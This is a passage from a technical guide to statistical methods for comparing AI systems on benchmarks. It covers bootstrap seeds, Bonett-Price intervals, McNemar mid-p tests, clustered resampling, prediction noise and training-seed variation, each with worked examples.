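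Because the seed is arbitrary, an analyst can also try several and report the most convenient result. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, imagine a trial statistician who finds no drug effect, reruns the analysis with a different seed, finds a significant effect and submits the second result. They call this a form of p-hacking. Their paper is about machine-learning estimators, where the seed affects the estimate itself, and they recommend averaging over enough random draws.

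For the bootstrap, the equivalent remedy is to raise B. Suppose unlimited resampling would give a p-value of 0.06. With 1,000 resamples, about 8% of seeds would give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so an analyst who tried ten seeds would have a better than even chance of finding at least one. With 10,000 resamples, practically no seed would. The analyst should fix the larger B in advance, because adding resamples until the p-value falls below 0.05 also favors a significant result.

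Kong and Li used the seed 20260714, which looks like the date 14 July 2026. A date is a reasonable choice because it gives readers less reason to suspect that someone picked the seed for its result.

### Seeds across sub-tasks

When several properties of each item are scored, such as the name, date and amount extracted from an invoice, each resample should use the same items for every property. A hard-to-read invoice may affect all its fields, so the deltas for different properties tend to vary together. If two properties each have a standard error of 2.13 points and their per-item deltas have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 1.85 points. Resampling each property separately would lose the correlation and give 1.51 points, making the interval too narrow.

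The safest method is to draw one list of row numbers per resample and apply it to every column of the table. Restarting the same seed for each property gives the same lists only if every property has the same rows in the same order. A few missing values would break the match.

The contrastive-decoding paper applies the same redrawn items to every training method, which preserves the pairing. But as described, it draws a separate set for each of ten training runs and then averages over the runs. All ten runs use the same test items, so averaging over separate draws would remove some of the uncertainty about the choice of items. If every run produced identical per-item deltas, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of √10 (about 3.2).

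Sub-tasks with different items need independent draws. Suppose an analyst calls the same bootstrap function for each of ten 50-item sub-tasks, and the function resets to the same seed on each call. Whenever item 7 of the first sub-task appears twice in a resample, item 7 of every other sub-task does too. Each sub-task's interval is still valid, but the shared seed creates an artificial correlation between the sub-tasks' resampled deltas.

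This matters when the analyst combines the sub-task deltas, for example by averaging all ten within each resample. The procedure then draws the ten items that share a position together, as though the benchmark had 50 bundles instead of 500 separate items. The standard error of the average is typically wrong by about 10%, in either direction, and raising B does not fix this. If every sub-task lists its items from easy to hard, the error may be larger and less random.

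Creating one generator at the start and drawing from it for each sub-task in turn avoids this problem. Parallel computing needs more care because the software may copy the generator to each process. If ten processes with identical copies each produce 1,000 resamples of the same data, the analyst has the same 1,000 resamples counted ten times. The Monte Carlo error and the smallest attainable p-value are then those of B = 1,000, even though the output reports 10,000.

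NumPy, Python's main numerical library, can "spawn" separate generators from a single seed, and their streams are independent with very high probability. NumPy's *Parallel random number generation* also describes seeding with a list, such as a sub-task number followed by a main seed, so that each sub-task's draws stay the same if more sub-tasks are added later. It warns against adding the numbers instead, because runs with nearby main seeds will then share many streams. Kong and Li seeded their 1,000 label shuffles with consecutive numbers starting from 20260714. That is harmless within one run, but a repeat seeded with the next day's date would reuse 999 of the 1,000 seeds, so its close agreement with the first run would be almost useless for judging Monte Carlo error.

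## When is the interval too narrow?

The bootstrap can only redraw items that are in the benchmark. If the new system would lose 5% of the questions in the wider pool but happens to lose none of the 25 in the test, no resample will contain a loss, and the percentile interval will be too narrow. The problem is smaller when the test has many wins and losses, as in the running example. It can be severe on a small test, or on a large one where the two systems almost always agree.

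### Four wins and no losses

Suppose a test has 25 items, and the new system wins four, loses none and ties on 21. The mean delta is +16 points. Each draw picks a tie with probability 21/25, so a resample contains no wins with probability (21/25)²⁵, or 0.013. That is less than 0.025, so the 2.5th percentile is one win in 25. The 95% percentile interval runs from +4 to +32 points, and an analyst would call the lead significant.

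But four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125 for the same data, which is not significant.

The disagreement arises because the test has no losses. Even if the new system would lose 10% of the questions in the pool, a 25-item test would show no losses about 7% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a fair number of losses in the pool, but no resample can contain any.

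Adding items on which the systems tie doesn't help. With four wins and no losses in 5,000 items, the probability that a resample contains no wins is 0.018, so the percentile interval still excludes zero even though the exact p-value is still 0.125.

According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, the percentile interval is too narrow in small samples even when the data are perfectly normal. Its standard error is calculated by dividing by n instead of n − 1, and it in effect uses the normal multiplier of 1.96 instead of the larger one from the t distribution. Together these make the interval about 18% too narrow with ten items and 7% too narrow with 25. Correcting both in the example widens the interval to between +0.6 and +31.4 points, which still excludes zero.

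The extreme case is a test with no discordant items. If the systems agree on all 25 items, every resampled mean delta is zero, so the percentile interval has zero width. This wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the difference, since two systems that disagree on one question in ten would still agree on all 25 items about 7% of the time.

### One extra win and one extra loss

Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a simple repair. The analyst adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, then applies the ordinary paired formula. With w wins, l losses and n items, the adjusted shares are

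p₁ = (w + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (l + 1)/(n + 2),

and the 95% interval is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √{[p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²]/(n + 2)}.

In the example, the shares are 5/27 and 1/27. The centre of the interval moves from 16 points to 14.8, the standard error is 8.6 points, and the interval runs from about −2 to +32. The upper end is almost the same as the percentile interval's, but the lower end now allows for losses that the test didn't happen to include. With no discordant items in 25, the formula gives an interval from −10 to +10 points instead of one with zero width. On very small tests the interval can extend beyond the possible range, so the R function in *Wald CI BonettPrice paired 2x2* (2024) cuts it off at −100 and +100 points.

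For a p-value, the exact McNemar test is safe but too strict. With four discordant items its smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so no result could be significant. The mid-p version is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed split, where the exact test counts all of it. When wins and losses are unequal, the two-sided formula is

mid-p = exact p − P(observed split),

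where the last term is the chance that fair coin tosses give exactly that number of wins and losses. Four wins to none has a chance of 1/16, so the mid-p value is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625. Under the exact test, a clean sweep needs six discordant items to be significant at the 5% level. Under mid-p it needs five.

Unlike the exact test, the mid-p test doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. If there are exactly five discordant items and the two systems are equally good, one system will win all five 6.25% of the time, and each of those results will be significant under mid-p. But the number of discordant items varies from test to test, and for many other numbers the false positive rate is well below 5%.

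Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs, listing every possible outcome instead of simulating. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5% and averaged 3.5%. The exact test averaged 2.0%, and only 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer. The plain z version of McNemar's test averaged 4.3% and went over 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never beyond 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test or the version with a small-sample correction, because both miss too many real differences.

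### Coverage in the evalstats simulations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) presents a large comparison of these methods, published along with evalstats, a Python package that chooses among them automatically. Its simulations covered tests of 15 to 100 items and used two kinds of data.

The synthetic data came from invented pairs of systems whose true difference was known. Their pass rates ranged from 2% to 98%, their results on the same item ranged from nearly unrelated to nearly identical, and the true difference was zero, small or moderate. Arawjo added stress scenarios in which almost all the wins go to one system. In the near-ceiling scenario, both systems pass 90% of items, one system alone passes another 8%, and the other never wins. For the real data, Arawjo drew small random subsets from large benchmarks that real models had already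 answered, and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and the benchmarks included MMLU and HellaSwag.

The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the difference between two systems with right-or-wrong scores:

| Items | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap, synthetic data | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
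| Percentile bootstrap, real data | 83.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Bonett-Price, synthetic data | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Bonett-Price, real data | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

BCa intervals, which adjust for skew, did worse than plain percentile intervals. Their coverage was 55% with 15 synthetic items and 86% with 100. Adjusting for skew also can't make up for losses that are missing from the sample.

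Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and writes that on paired right-or-wrong data no bootstrap interval reached nominal coverage even at 100. This holds for the synthetic data, but on the real data the percentile interval had about the right coverage from 80 items upwards. The case against the bootstrap is strong at 15 or 30 items on both kinds of data, but at 80 or 100 it depends on whether the comparison resembles the stress scenarios.

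The gap between the two kinds of data is so large because many of the synthetic pairs produce very few discordant items. In the near-ceiling scenario, 29% of 15-item tests contain no discordant items, so their intervals have zero width and miss the true difference of eight points. The worst coverage in any synthetic setting was 1%. Two systems that truly differ on one item in 1,000 would give coverage about that low, because a 15-item test would nearly always show no difference between them.

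The Bonett-Price intervals averaged 32 points wide on the real data and 26 on the synthetic data, which suggests that the real comparisons had noticeably more items that only one model got right. The real-data figures are therefore the better guide for comparing two different models of middling accuracy. The synthetic figures are a warning for comparisons with accuracies near 0% or 100%, or between two versions of nearly the same system.

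### Why there were so few false positives

On the synthetic data, the percentile interval wrongly excluded zero in only 2.3% of comparisons between equally good systems, even though its coverage was 63%. An interval that misses the true difference so often might be expected to produce many false positives.

The explanation is that false positives can occur only when the true difference is zero, and zero is exactly where a collapsed interval sits. Consider two 25-item comparisons:

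- Two equally good systems each win 5% of items. Most tests have fewer than four discordant items, and then the percentile interval always includes zero. It excludes zero in about 2% of tests, so its coverage is 98%.
- The new system truly wins 2% of items and never loses. In 60% of tests there is no discordant item, and the interval shrinks to zero and misses the true difference of two points. Coverage is about 40%.

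A low average false positive rate is therefore no evidence that the interval has the right width. The average also hides bad settings. Arawjo measured false positives on the real data by swapping the two models' scores at random on each item, which makes them equally good by construction:

| Test | 20 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 3.7% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 12.7% |
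| McNemar mid-p | 2.1% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| Exact McNemar | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 6.3% |

The exact test's true false-positive rate can't exceed 5%, so its worst figure of 6.3% must be simulation noise. Each setting had only 300 simulated tests, and the highest of many noisy figures tends to be too high. Noise probably also explains much of the mid-p test's excess over 5% in its worst figure of 8.7%, since Fagerland and colleagues found no violation of the 5% level when they listed every outcome. The bootstrap's 12.7% is too far above 5% for noise alone to explain.

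evalstats uses mid-p by default for a single right-or-wrong comparison and prints it beside the Bonett-Price interval. The two usually agree about significance, but not always. For five wins and no losses in 500 items, mid-p is 0.031, while the Bonett-Price interval just includes zero, running from −0.03 to +2.0 points.

### The normal approximation and a Bayesian alternative

The closed formula that Miller recommends has the same weakness as the bootstrap. For four wins and no losses in 25 items, it gives an interval of +1.6 to +30.4 points, and with no discordant items the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use this normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. They add that the problem remains in a benchmark with thousands of items if it consists of small sub-tasks that each need their own interval.

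Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. On 100-item tests, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained a single model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons on small tests, both the bootstrap and the normal approximation gave intervals with coverage well below the nominal level. They decline to name an exact number of items at which the approximation becomes safe, because that number depends on the data.

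They recommend a Bayesian interval instead. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and update it. In the paired version, the analyst:

1. draws 10,000 candidate combinations of the two systems' true accuracies and the correlation between their results, treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely
2. weights each candidate by how probable it makes the observed two-by-two table
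3. redraws candidates in proportion to their weights
4. reads off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the difference in accuracy.

The interval doesn't collapse when the test shows no losses, because candidates in which the new system sometimes loses still keep some weight. In the simulations, the interval's coverage was close to nominal at every size.

That result is unsurprising, because the simulated accuracies came from the same prior that the method assumes, which gives a Bayesian interval the right average coverage almost by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also ran a more useful test, with models that were better or worse than the prior implies. The Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

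Arawjo compared the Bayesian method with Bonett-Price and preferred Bonett-Price. Bonett-Price's lowest coverage across settings was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian interval, and its false positive rate was 1.2% instead of 2.3%. Neither difference is enough to show that Bonett-Price is better. With 300 simulated tests per setting, a coverage figure near 90% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gap in lowest coverage could be due to chance. Both false positive rates are well under 5%, and lowering the rate further makes real differences harder to detect. The intervals were about equally wide on average.

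A better reason to prefer Bonett-Price is that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items, according to Arawjo. The likely cause is its fixed set of 10,000 candidates. As the test grows, fewer of them fit the data, until the interval depends on only a few. More candidates should help, but Bonett-Price needs no simulation and has no such limit.

Arawjo could have chosen a narrower interval, an adjusted version of one by May and Johnson. On the synthetic data, it averaged 21 points in width, compared with 26 for Bonett-Price, and its average coverage was 96%. Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst setting. An analyst comparing two ordinary models on a moderately difficult test might reasonably choose it instead.

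### Graded scores

The percentile interval is more reliable with graded scores, because most items have a non-zero delta. On Arawjo's synthetic scores between 0 and 1, its coverage was 91.7% at 15 items and 94.5% at 100. An ordinary t interval on the per-item deltas covered about 95% at every size, so it is the easier choice for a plain mean on a small test.

The interval can be too narrow for heavily skewed measures, such as cost or completion time, because a few very large values strongly affect the mean and a small sample may contain none of them. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* tests intervals on an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. The percentile interval needs about 2,400 observations, and the ordinary t interval about 4,800, before the error rate on each side is within 0.25 percentage points of the intended 2.5%.

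A bootstrap-t interval needs only about 100 observations. For each resample, the analyst subtracts the observed mean from the resample's mean and divides by that resample's standard error. The percentiles of these ratios replace the usual t multipliers, which lets the interval extend further on the side of the long tail. Pairing may also reduce the problem. If both systems have similarly skewed completion times, the long tails partly cancel in the per-item differences, making the differences more symmetrical than the times.

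### When the choice of method stops mattering

In one set of simulations the answer was about 50 to 100 items. Romano, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Interval Estimation for the Difference between Correlated Proportions*, compared the ordinary paired formula with Bonett-Price:

| Items | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | 89% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Bonett-Price | 97% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

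With 50 or more items, the average interval widths were also nearly the same. But these were easy conditions. In the one population that Romano and colleagues described in full, 53% of the pairs were discordant, so a sample of 50 would contain about 26 discordant pairs. The near-ceiling scenario in evalstats would need more than 300 items to produce as many.

Counting discordant items reconciles these results. If there are d of them and they are only a small part of the test, the Bonett-Price adjustment widens the ordinary interval by a fraction of about 1/d. That is roughly 4% with 25 discordant items and 1% with 100. Some worked cases show the same convergence:

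| Wins, losses and items | Percentile interval | Bonett-Price interval | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 and 25 | +4 to +32 | −2 to +32 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 8, 2 and 50 | 0 to +24 | −1 to +24 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
| 70, 45 and 500 | +0.8 to +9.2 | +0.8 to +9.2 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

As a rule of thumb, the choice of interval matters little once there are about 25 discordant items, with several favoring each system. P-values from different tests need more discordant items before they agree. With a split of 18 to 7, the exact test gives 0.043 and the mid-p test gives 0.029. However many items there are, the choice of test can move a result close to 0.05 across that threshold.

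The number of items needed to get about 25 discordant ones depends on how often the systems disagree. At the running example's rate of 23%, about 110 items are enough. Two systems that disagree on 5% of items need 500, and a model and a compressed copy that disagree on 1% need 2,500. The running example has 115 discordant items, but its ten sub-tasks average only 11 or 12 each. With that few discordant items, Bonett-Price intervals are about 4% wider than the ordinary ones, which is less than 1/d because nearly a quarter of the items are discordant. If a sub-task's discordant items are split unusually unevenly between the systems, the difference could still be significant by one method and not by another.

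## What should be resampled, and which randomness does it capture?

Each bootstrap so far has redrawn single items, as though every item had been chosen independently. Many benchmarks contain items that share a source, such as several questions about one passage or several coding tasks from one software project. If a passage suits the new system, that system will do better than the baseline on most of its questions, and a different passage might have suited the baseline. The analyst should therefore redraw the largest unit whose members share a cause of error, and keep all its items together. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does this in a comparison with 154 test instances from 24 data tables, redrawing whole tables with all their instances.

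### Eight properties on each record

Suppose two systems extract eight properties, such as the date and the amount, from each of 100 invoices. The new system gets five properties right that the baseline gets wrong on each of 20 invoices, and the reverse happens on each of 12 others. The systems tie on all other properties. Over all 800 property rows, the new system has 100 wins and 60 losses, so the mean delta is +5.0 points.

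| Redrawn unit | Number of units | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property row | 800 | 1.57 points | +1.9 to +8.1 | 0.001 |
| Whole invoice | 100 | 3.50 points | −1.9 to +11.9 | 0.15 |

Redrawing the 800 rows separately breaks up the blocks of five and treats the 100 wins as independent evidence, although they come from only 20 invoices. Redrawing whole invoices keeps the blocks intact, and the apparently strong result disappears. Averaging the eight deltas on each invoice and then redrawing the 100 averages is a shortcut that gives the same answer.

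This shortcut gives every record equal weight, even if the records have different numbers of properties. To give every property equal weight instead, the analyst resamples whole records, adds up their deltas and divides by the number of properties in that resample.

The problem arises only when the analyst pools properties. If the analyst tests the date alone, each invoice contributes one row, so an ordinary bootstrap over the 100 invoices is correct.

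*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reduces each of 403 Earth-science tasks to a single score before resampling tasks. An answer with several fields gets the average of its field scores, and six measures of tool use are combined into one composite score. On that composite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Qwen3.5-35B by 19.3 points, with an interval from 17.2 to 21.4.

### The clustered standard error

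Miller gives a formula for paired differences that does the same job without resampling. With n rows in total, and d for the delta on one row, it is equivalent to

SE(clustered) = (1/n) × √{Σ over clusters [Σ over rows in the cluster (d − mean delta)]²}.

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. In the invoice example, the deviations add up to 4.6 on each of the 20 invoices where the new system does better, −5.4 on each of the 12 where the baseline does better, and −0.4 on each of the rest. The squares of these sums total 784. The square root of 784 is 28, and 28/800 is 0.035, or 3.5 points.

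The design effect is the clustered variance divided by the variance that ignores clustering. For clusters of m rows each, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the correlation between the deltas of two rows in the same cluster. Here the design effect is 4.96 and ρ is about 0.57. The 800 rows contain about as much information as 161 independent ones.

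### How much clustering matters on real benchmarks

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks in 2024, using Anthropic's models of the time:

| Benchmark | Cluster | Items per cluster | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Passage | About 16 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Passage | About 3 | 1.10 |

These ratios are for one model's score and don't carry over directly to a comparison. A difficult passage lowers both systems' scores, so some of the shared difficulty cancels in the deltas. But a passage can suit one system much better than the other, and that effect does not cancel, so the analyst should compute the clustered error from the deltas.

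In recent benchmarks, the effect of resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons ranges from modest to very large. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals by four models on 200 sets of papers. Each set produces six comparisons between models, all based on the same papers and four proposals. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11 to 27%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

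At the other extreme, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) builds many industrial-maintenance questions from each of its rules. The intra-cluster correlation averages about 0.90 and the design effect is about 40, so the benchmark is only about as informative as 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. When the analysis used one accuracy figure per rule, none of the four closest comparisons between top models was significant.

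Redrawing source records instead of items sometimes leaves the conclusions unchanged, as it did in *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how prompt wording affects models that act as judges. The paper also reports a bug worth checking for in other scripts. For two of its four tasks, the script had gone back to redrawing items without warning, but still labelled the intervals as source-clustered. Printing the number of redrawn units beside each interval would make this mistake easy to spot.

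### Too few clusters, or the wrong ones

Redrawing whole clusters works poorly when there are only a few of them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each maths problem template. Only the number of templates changed:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, redrawing problems as independent | Coverage, redrawing templates |
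|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The third column comes from the closed formula, which for a mean agrees with an ordinary item bootstrap. Redrawing templates is clearly better, but ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary. The problem is worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 repositories. With 40 tasks from two repositories, redrawing repositories gave 53% coverage. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample contained the same 40 tasks, so the interval had no width.

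An analyst with few clusters can estimate ρ from earlier results on a wider set of sources, then multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in Qiu's concentrated tests, which concerned the average accuracy of single systems. To compare two systems, the analyst should estimate ρ from the deltas between earlier pairs of systems.

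Resampling units can also be too large. Items from the same subject often have correlated scores, but if every new edition of the benchmark would keep the same mix of subjects, the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, whose problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each test took all its problems from 12 of the combinations, ordinary intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time. When every test kept the same mix, they covered it 99% of the time. High correlation within groups is therefore not enough reason to resample whole groups, because the choice of groups must also be able to vary between editions of the benchmark.

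The effect of redrawing subjects varies a lot. Kotawala tested whether MMLU-Pro was large enough to detect, with 80% power, a gap of the size observed between each of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten. It was too small for four pairs when items were the unit, and for six when the 14 subjects were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) found that redrawing MMLU's 57 subjects raised the standard error of a combined score by only 3%, but MMLU was one part of that score, so the effect on MMLU alone must have been larger. Whether to redraw whole sub-tasks, such as subjects, depends on whether the overall verdict should extend to new ones.

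### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve an item on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise, and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the selection of questions. The two variances add up:

total variance of a delta = data variance + prediction variance.

An item bootstrap with one answer per item captures the total noise, because each recorded delta includes the randomness of that answer. Running the whole benchmark several times and reporting the spread of the overall scores captures only prediction noise. Wang criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone.

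To measure each kind of noise, Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of question-level results from many benchmarks. Wang computed the paired variance for every pair, and also split it into its two parts where the models had answered each question repeatedly (about 1,000 times for MATH500). The plots leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart, because it is clear which of those models is better.

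Wang's rule of thumb for paired standard errors is based on the finding that the total variance is predictable. For most benchmarks, Var(A − B) is close to Var(A), which is p(1 − p) for a model with accuracy p. An analyst who has only the headline accuracies can therefore estimate a rough paired standard error.

Wang explains this by supposing that two equally good models have the same chance u of solving a given question and answer it independently. The variance of the difference between their scores on that question is then 2u(1 − u). Across questions, u roughly follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which models solve many questions almost always or almost never. Averaging 2u(1 − u) over this distribution gives exactly p(1 − p). The rule fails on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when models do little better than guessing, where the noise is closer to that of two models with unrelated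 answers.

Wang also finds that paired prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels when their scores are subtracted, but the randomness in their answers does not. On MATH500, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. It was about a sixth for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified.

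Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang's example is HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, for models with about 50% accuracy:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
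| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, can't replace averaging over repeated answers to each question. At temperature zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always be right, and one with a 40% chance will always be wrong. Miller points out that this can turn prediction noise into data noise, which this averaging can't remove. In Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

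### Average the answers before resampling

With K answers from each system to every item, the analyst averages each system's K scores on an item, subtracts the averages to get one delta, and redraws the items. The variance of the mean delta is then

[data variance + (prediction variance)/K]/n.

Suppose a third of the variance in the running example were data noise and two thirds prediction noise, the split Miller derives for a single model when question difficulty is spread evenly. The standard error is 2.13 points with one answer per item. It would fall to 1.46 with five answers per item and to 1.23 with unlimited answers. Reducing it further would require more items.

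Pooling the answers as if they were extra items understates the standard error. Five answers to each of 500 items would give 2,500 rows and an apparent standard error of 0.95 points instead of 1.46. With enough answers per item, the pooled standard error would approach zero, even though the benchmark still has only 500 items. Each item's answers form a cluster, so the analyst has to resample whole items, keeping all of each item's answers together.

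An analyst can also use repeated answers to work out whether more answers per question would help. The variance of the averaged deltas still contains some prediction noise, so the analyst must subtract (prediction variance)/K to estimate the data variance. Without this correction, Wang's estimates from five answers per question on MATH500 had a typical relative error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The bootstrap interval needs no such correction, because the prediction noise left in the averages is part of the uncertainty it should include.

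Averaging over repeated attempts compares how often each system succeeds on a single attempt, which may not be what matters in use. Wang imagines two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Enough repeats would make the difference significant, but if each model answered by majority vote over many attempts, both would score 100%.

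### One trained model is not a training method

A researcher may want to claim that a new training method is better, not just that one trained model beats another. Retraining with a different seed changes the model's starting weights and the order of its training data, which produces a different model. An item bootstrap on one trained model doesn't measure this variation, though it is enough for a buyer choosing between two finished models. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), an audit of medical vision-language models, states that its question-level intervals cover sampling uncertainty only "for the evaluated checkpoints and cohort", where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a trained model.

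Adding more items doesn't remove training noise, because one training run affects the answers to many items at once. Suppose the running example compared two training methods, and the true advantage varied between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining this with the 2.13 points from the items gives a standard error of 2.92 for a claim about the methods. The interval would run from −0.7 to +10.7, so the result would no longer be significant.

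Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. These pairs produced more significant differences on the NQ benchmark than the random choice of questions would explain, and fewer on HellaSwag. A significant result on NQ may therefore show that two models really differ without showing that the methods that produced them do.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, a bootstrap procedure for claims about methods. Each round draws training runs and test items separately, both with replacement, and averages the scores of the drawn runs on the drawn items. If runs are paired across the two methods, as when two models are built from the same checkpoint, the procedure uses the same draw of runs for both methods. Otherwise it draws runs separately for each method but still uses the same items for both.

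Sellam and colleagues applied this to two ways of retraining BERT, an early language model, to reduce gender bias. They had 25 runs of each method and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. The correlation that measured bias was 0.064 lower with the second method. The one-sided sign-change p-value depended on what they redrew:

| Redrawn | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
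| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Redrawing only the runs treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, and redrawing only the occupations does the same with the 25 runs, so neither p-value supports a general claim about the two methods.

Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, trained models with five random seeds on data from home sensors. They found that averaging over the seeds and then resampling only participants or households made intervals about a fifth too narrow. In one comparison, this method gave an interval from +0.0004 to +0.0075, which excludes zero. When they resampled the seeds as well, the interval ran from −0.0031 to +0.0128, and they reported no effect.

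### Why three pairs of runs cannot be enough

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a test for researchers whose budget allows only a few training runs. For each seed, they train both the baseline and the new variant and record the difference in test accuracy. They compute a BCa bootstrap interval from these differences and run a sign-flip test on them. They may claim a significant improvement only if the interval lies above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

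Du tried this with three seeds on two image-classification datasets and one news-headline dataset. One change to the headline classifier improved accuracy by 1.03 points on average, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.24. No improvement in any of the experiments was significant under the protocol, which Du presents as deliberate caution about small gains.

With three seeds, though, the protocol could not have declared any gain significant, however large. Three deltas have 2³ = 8 possible patterns of signs. Even if all three favour the new method, both the observed pattern and its mirror image are as extreme as the result. The two-sided p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/8, or 0.25. (The reported 0.24 reflects simulation noise, because Du drew sign patterns at random instead of listing all eight.) In general, the minimum with n pairs of runs is 2/2ⁿ:

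| Pairs of runs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest two-sided p-value | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

Du suggests that five or more seeds would give the protocol reasonable power. But even if one system wins every pair, the result needs at least six pairs to be significant, just as the exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant items.

The bootstrap half of the protocol has the opposite weakness. A resampled mean of three deltas can't lie outside the range of those deltas, so the interval excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. If the methods are equally good and each delta is equally likely to favour either one, this happens 25% of the time. Du's check for false positives could not reveal the problem because it compared two identical models trained with the same seed, which made every delta exactly zero. Training the baseline twice with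 different seeds would have been a better check.

Redrawing only the seed deltas also treats the test items as fixed, so the interval leaves out data noise even with many seeds. A researcher with at least six pairs of runs could keep the item-level scores and redraw both runs and items. With only three pairs, a paired t-test can reach significance if the average delta is at least 2.5 times the standard deviation of the deltas, but it assumes the deltas are normally distributed, which three values can't confirm. It may be more honest to list the three deltas and limit any claim of significance to the models actually trained.

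## How is an overall verdict drawn from many sub-tasks?

An evaluation with many sub-tasks usually ends in a single claim that the new system is better overall. That could mean better on the average item, on the average of these particular sub-tasks, or on sub-tasks of this kind in general. Each meaning needs a different bootstrap:

| Better on | What to redraw | How to combine |
|---|---|---|
| The average item | All items, as one pool | Average all the per-item deltas |
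| The average of these sub-tasks | Items within each sub-task, keeping its size | Average the sub-task deltas equally |
| Sub-tasks of this kind in general | Whole sub-tasks | Average the deltas of the sub-tasks drawn |

In the running example every sub-task has 50 items, so the overall delta is +5.0 points under all of these readings, and only its uncertainty differs between them. If the sub-tasks had different numbers of items, the delta would differ too.

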